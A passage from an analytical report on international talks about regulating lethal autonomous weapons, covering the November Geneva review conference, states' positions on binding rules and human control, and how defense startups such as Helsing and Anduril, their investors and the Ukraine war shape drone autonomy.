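| November 16–21 | Review conference, Geneva | 98 states back a binding instrument; the conference agrees to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 |

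Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to start by the end of the year. Instead, the delegates extended the talks for two years and left open whether the result would be binding.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and Russia's opposition in particular weakened the outcome, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. If all 98 supporters belong to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its members, which would be enough for a treaty under many voting rules but not under the convention's. The supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did with antipersonnel mines in 1997, but the largest producers would probably stay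 out again.

Germany is not clearly on either side. Eckert reports that it argued in Geneva that a person need not have permanent, direct control of a weapon. Diplomats there have increasingly replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is closer to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". A state can accept the new wording and still allow nearly any weapon in some context.

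cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from a European policy institute, objects to limits that nobody can verify, much as Eric Schmidt's AI commission did. The objection has less force for most of what is flying in Ukraine, where a person already picks the target and an army would give up little by promising to continue. And if every government waits for verification, a forum that needs unanimity gives Russia the power to keep them all waiting.

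The startups played a very small visible part in these talks. Accounts of the November conference mention governments, the UN, the Pope, the Red Cross, campaigners and an AI researcher, but no defense company or trade association. Helsing says it wants to contribute to "international guidelines in this field", but there seems to be no public record of Helsing, Anduril or Shield AI proposing treaty language. They may have spoken privately to their own governments, which would make sense because a company that dislikes a treaty needs only one state to object, and several were going to object anyway.

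Startups' lack of a public role in the talks also suggests that opposition to binding rules has other causes. Russia resisted such rules at least as hard as the United States, and venture capital can't explain its resistance because its arms industry belongs largely to the state.

### Investors, customers and the war

Anduril and Helsing both raise private money to build weapons before anyone orders them, and both sell software that lets one person direct many drones. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze observe that the companies' videos also look alike. But Anduril's Palmer Luckey rejects a general rule against machines pulling the trigger, while Helsing's Scherf says that his machines make no decisions. This difference suggests that venture funding does not determine what executives say about human control.

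The two companies differ most obviously in their audience. European armed forces asked for a human in the loop, and Scherf says many of his employees came from outside the defense industry and want to be able to stand behind their products morally. His company therefore has commercial reasons to promise restraint. However, this compares only two companies, and their founders may simply believe different things.

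Funding makes more difference to what the companies build. Helsing put target recognition into the HX-2 and says it could have made the drone more autonomous, so most of the engineering for an autonomous weapon exists whether or not a customer wants one. The European fund's condition doesn't prevent this, but it would have more effect if governments attached it to purchases, because even a company with billions in private capital needs buyers for its drones.

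The war in Ukraine is the best explanation for the adoption of terminal guidance, which units needed and local and foreign companies then supplied. It is a weaker explanation for weapons that choose their own targets, because Russia and Ukraine face the same jamming but Russia has gone further with the V2U. CSIS attributes this to Russia lacking the ethical and legal limits that Western countries observe.

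Germany may be a better test than any of these comparisons. Helsing has said that it leaves the decision to attack with people because of its own commitment and because its customers demand it. The German military no longer insists on human interaction in every case. If the military orders a weapon that can lay down suppressive fire without further approval, Helsing will have to decide whether its own commitment is enough reason to refuse.
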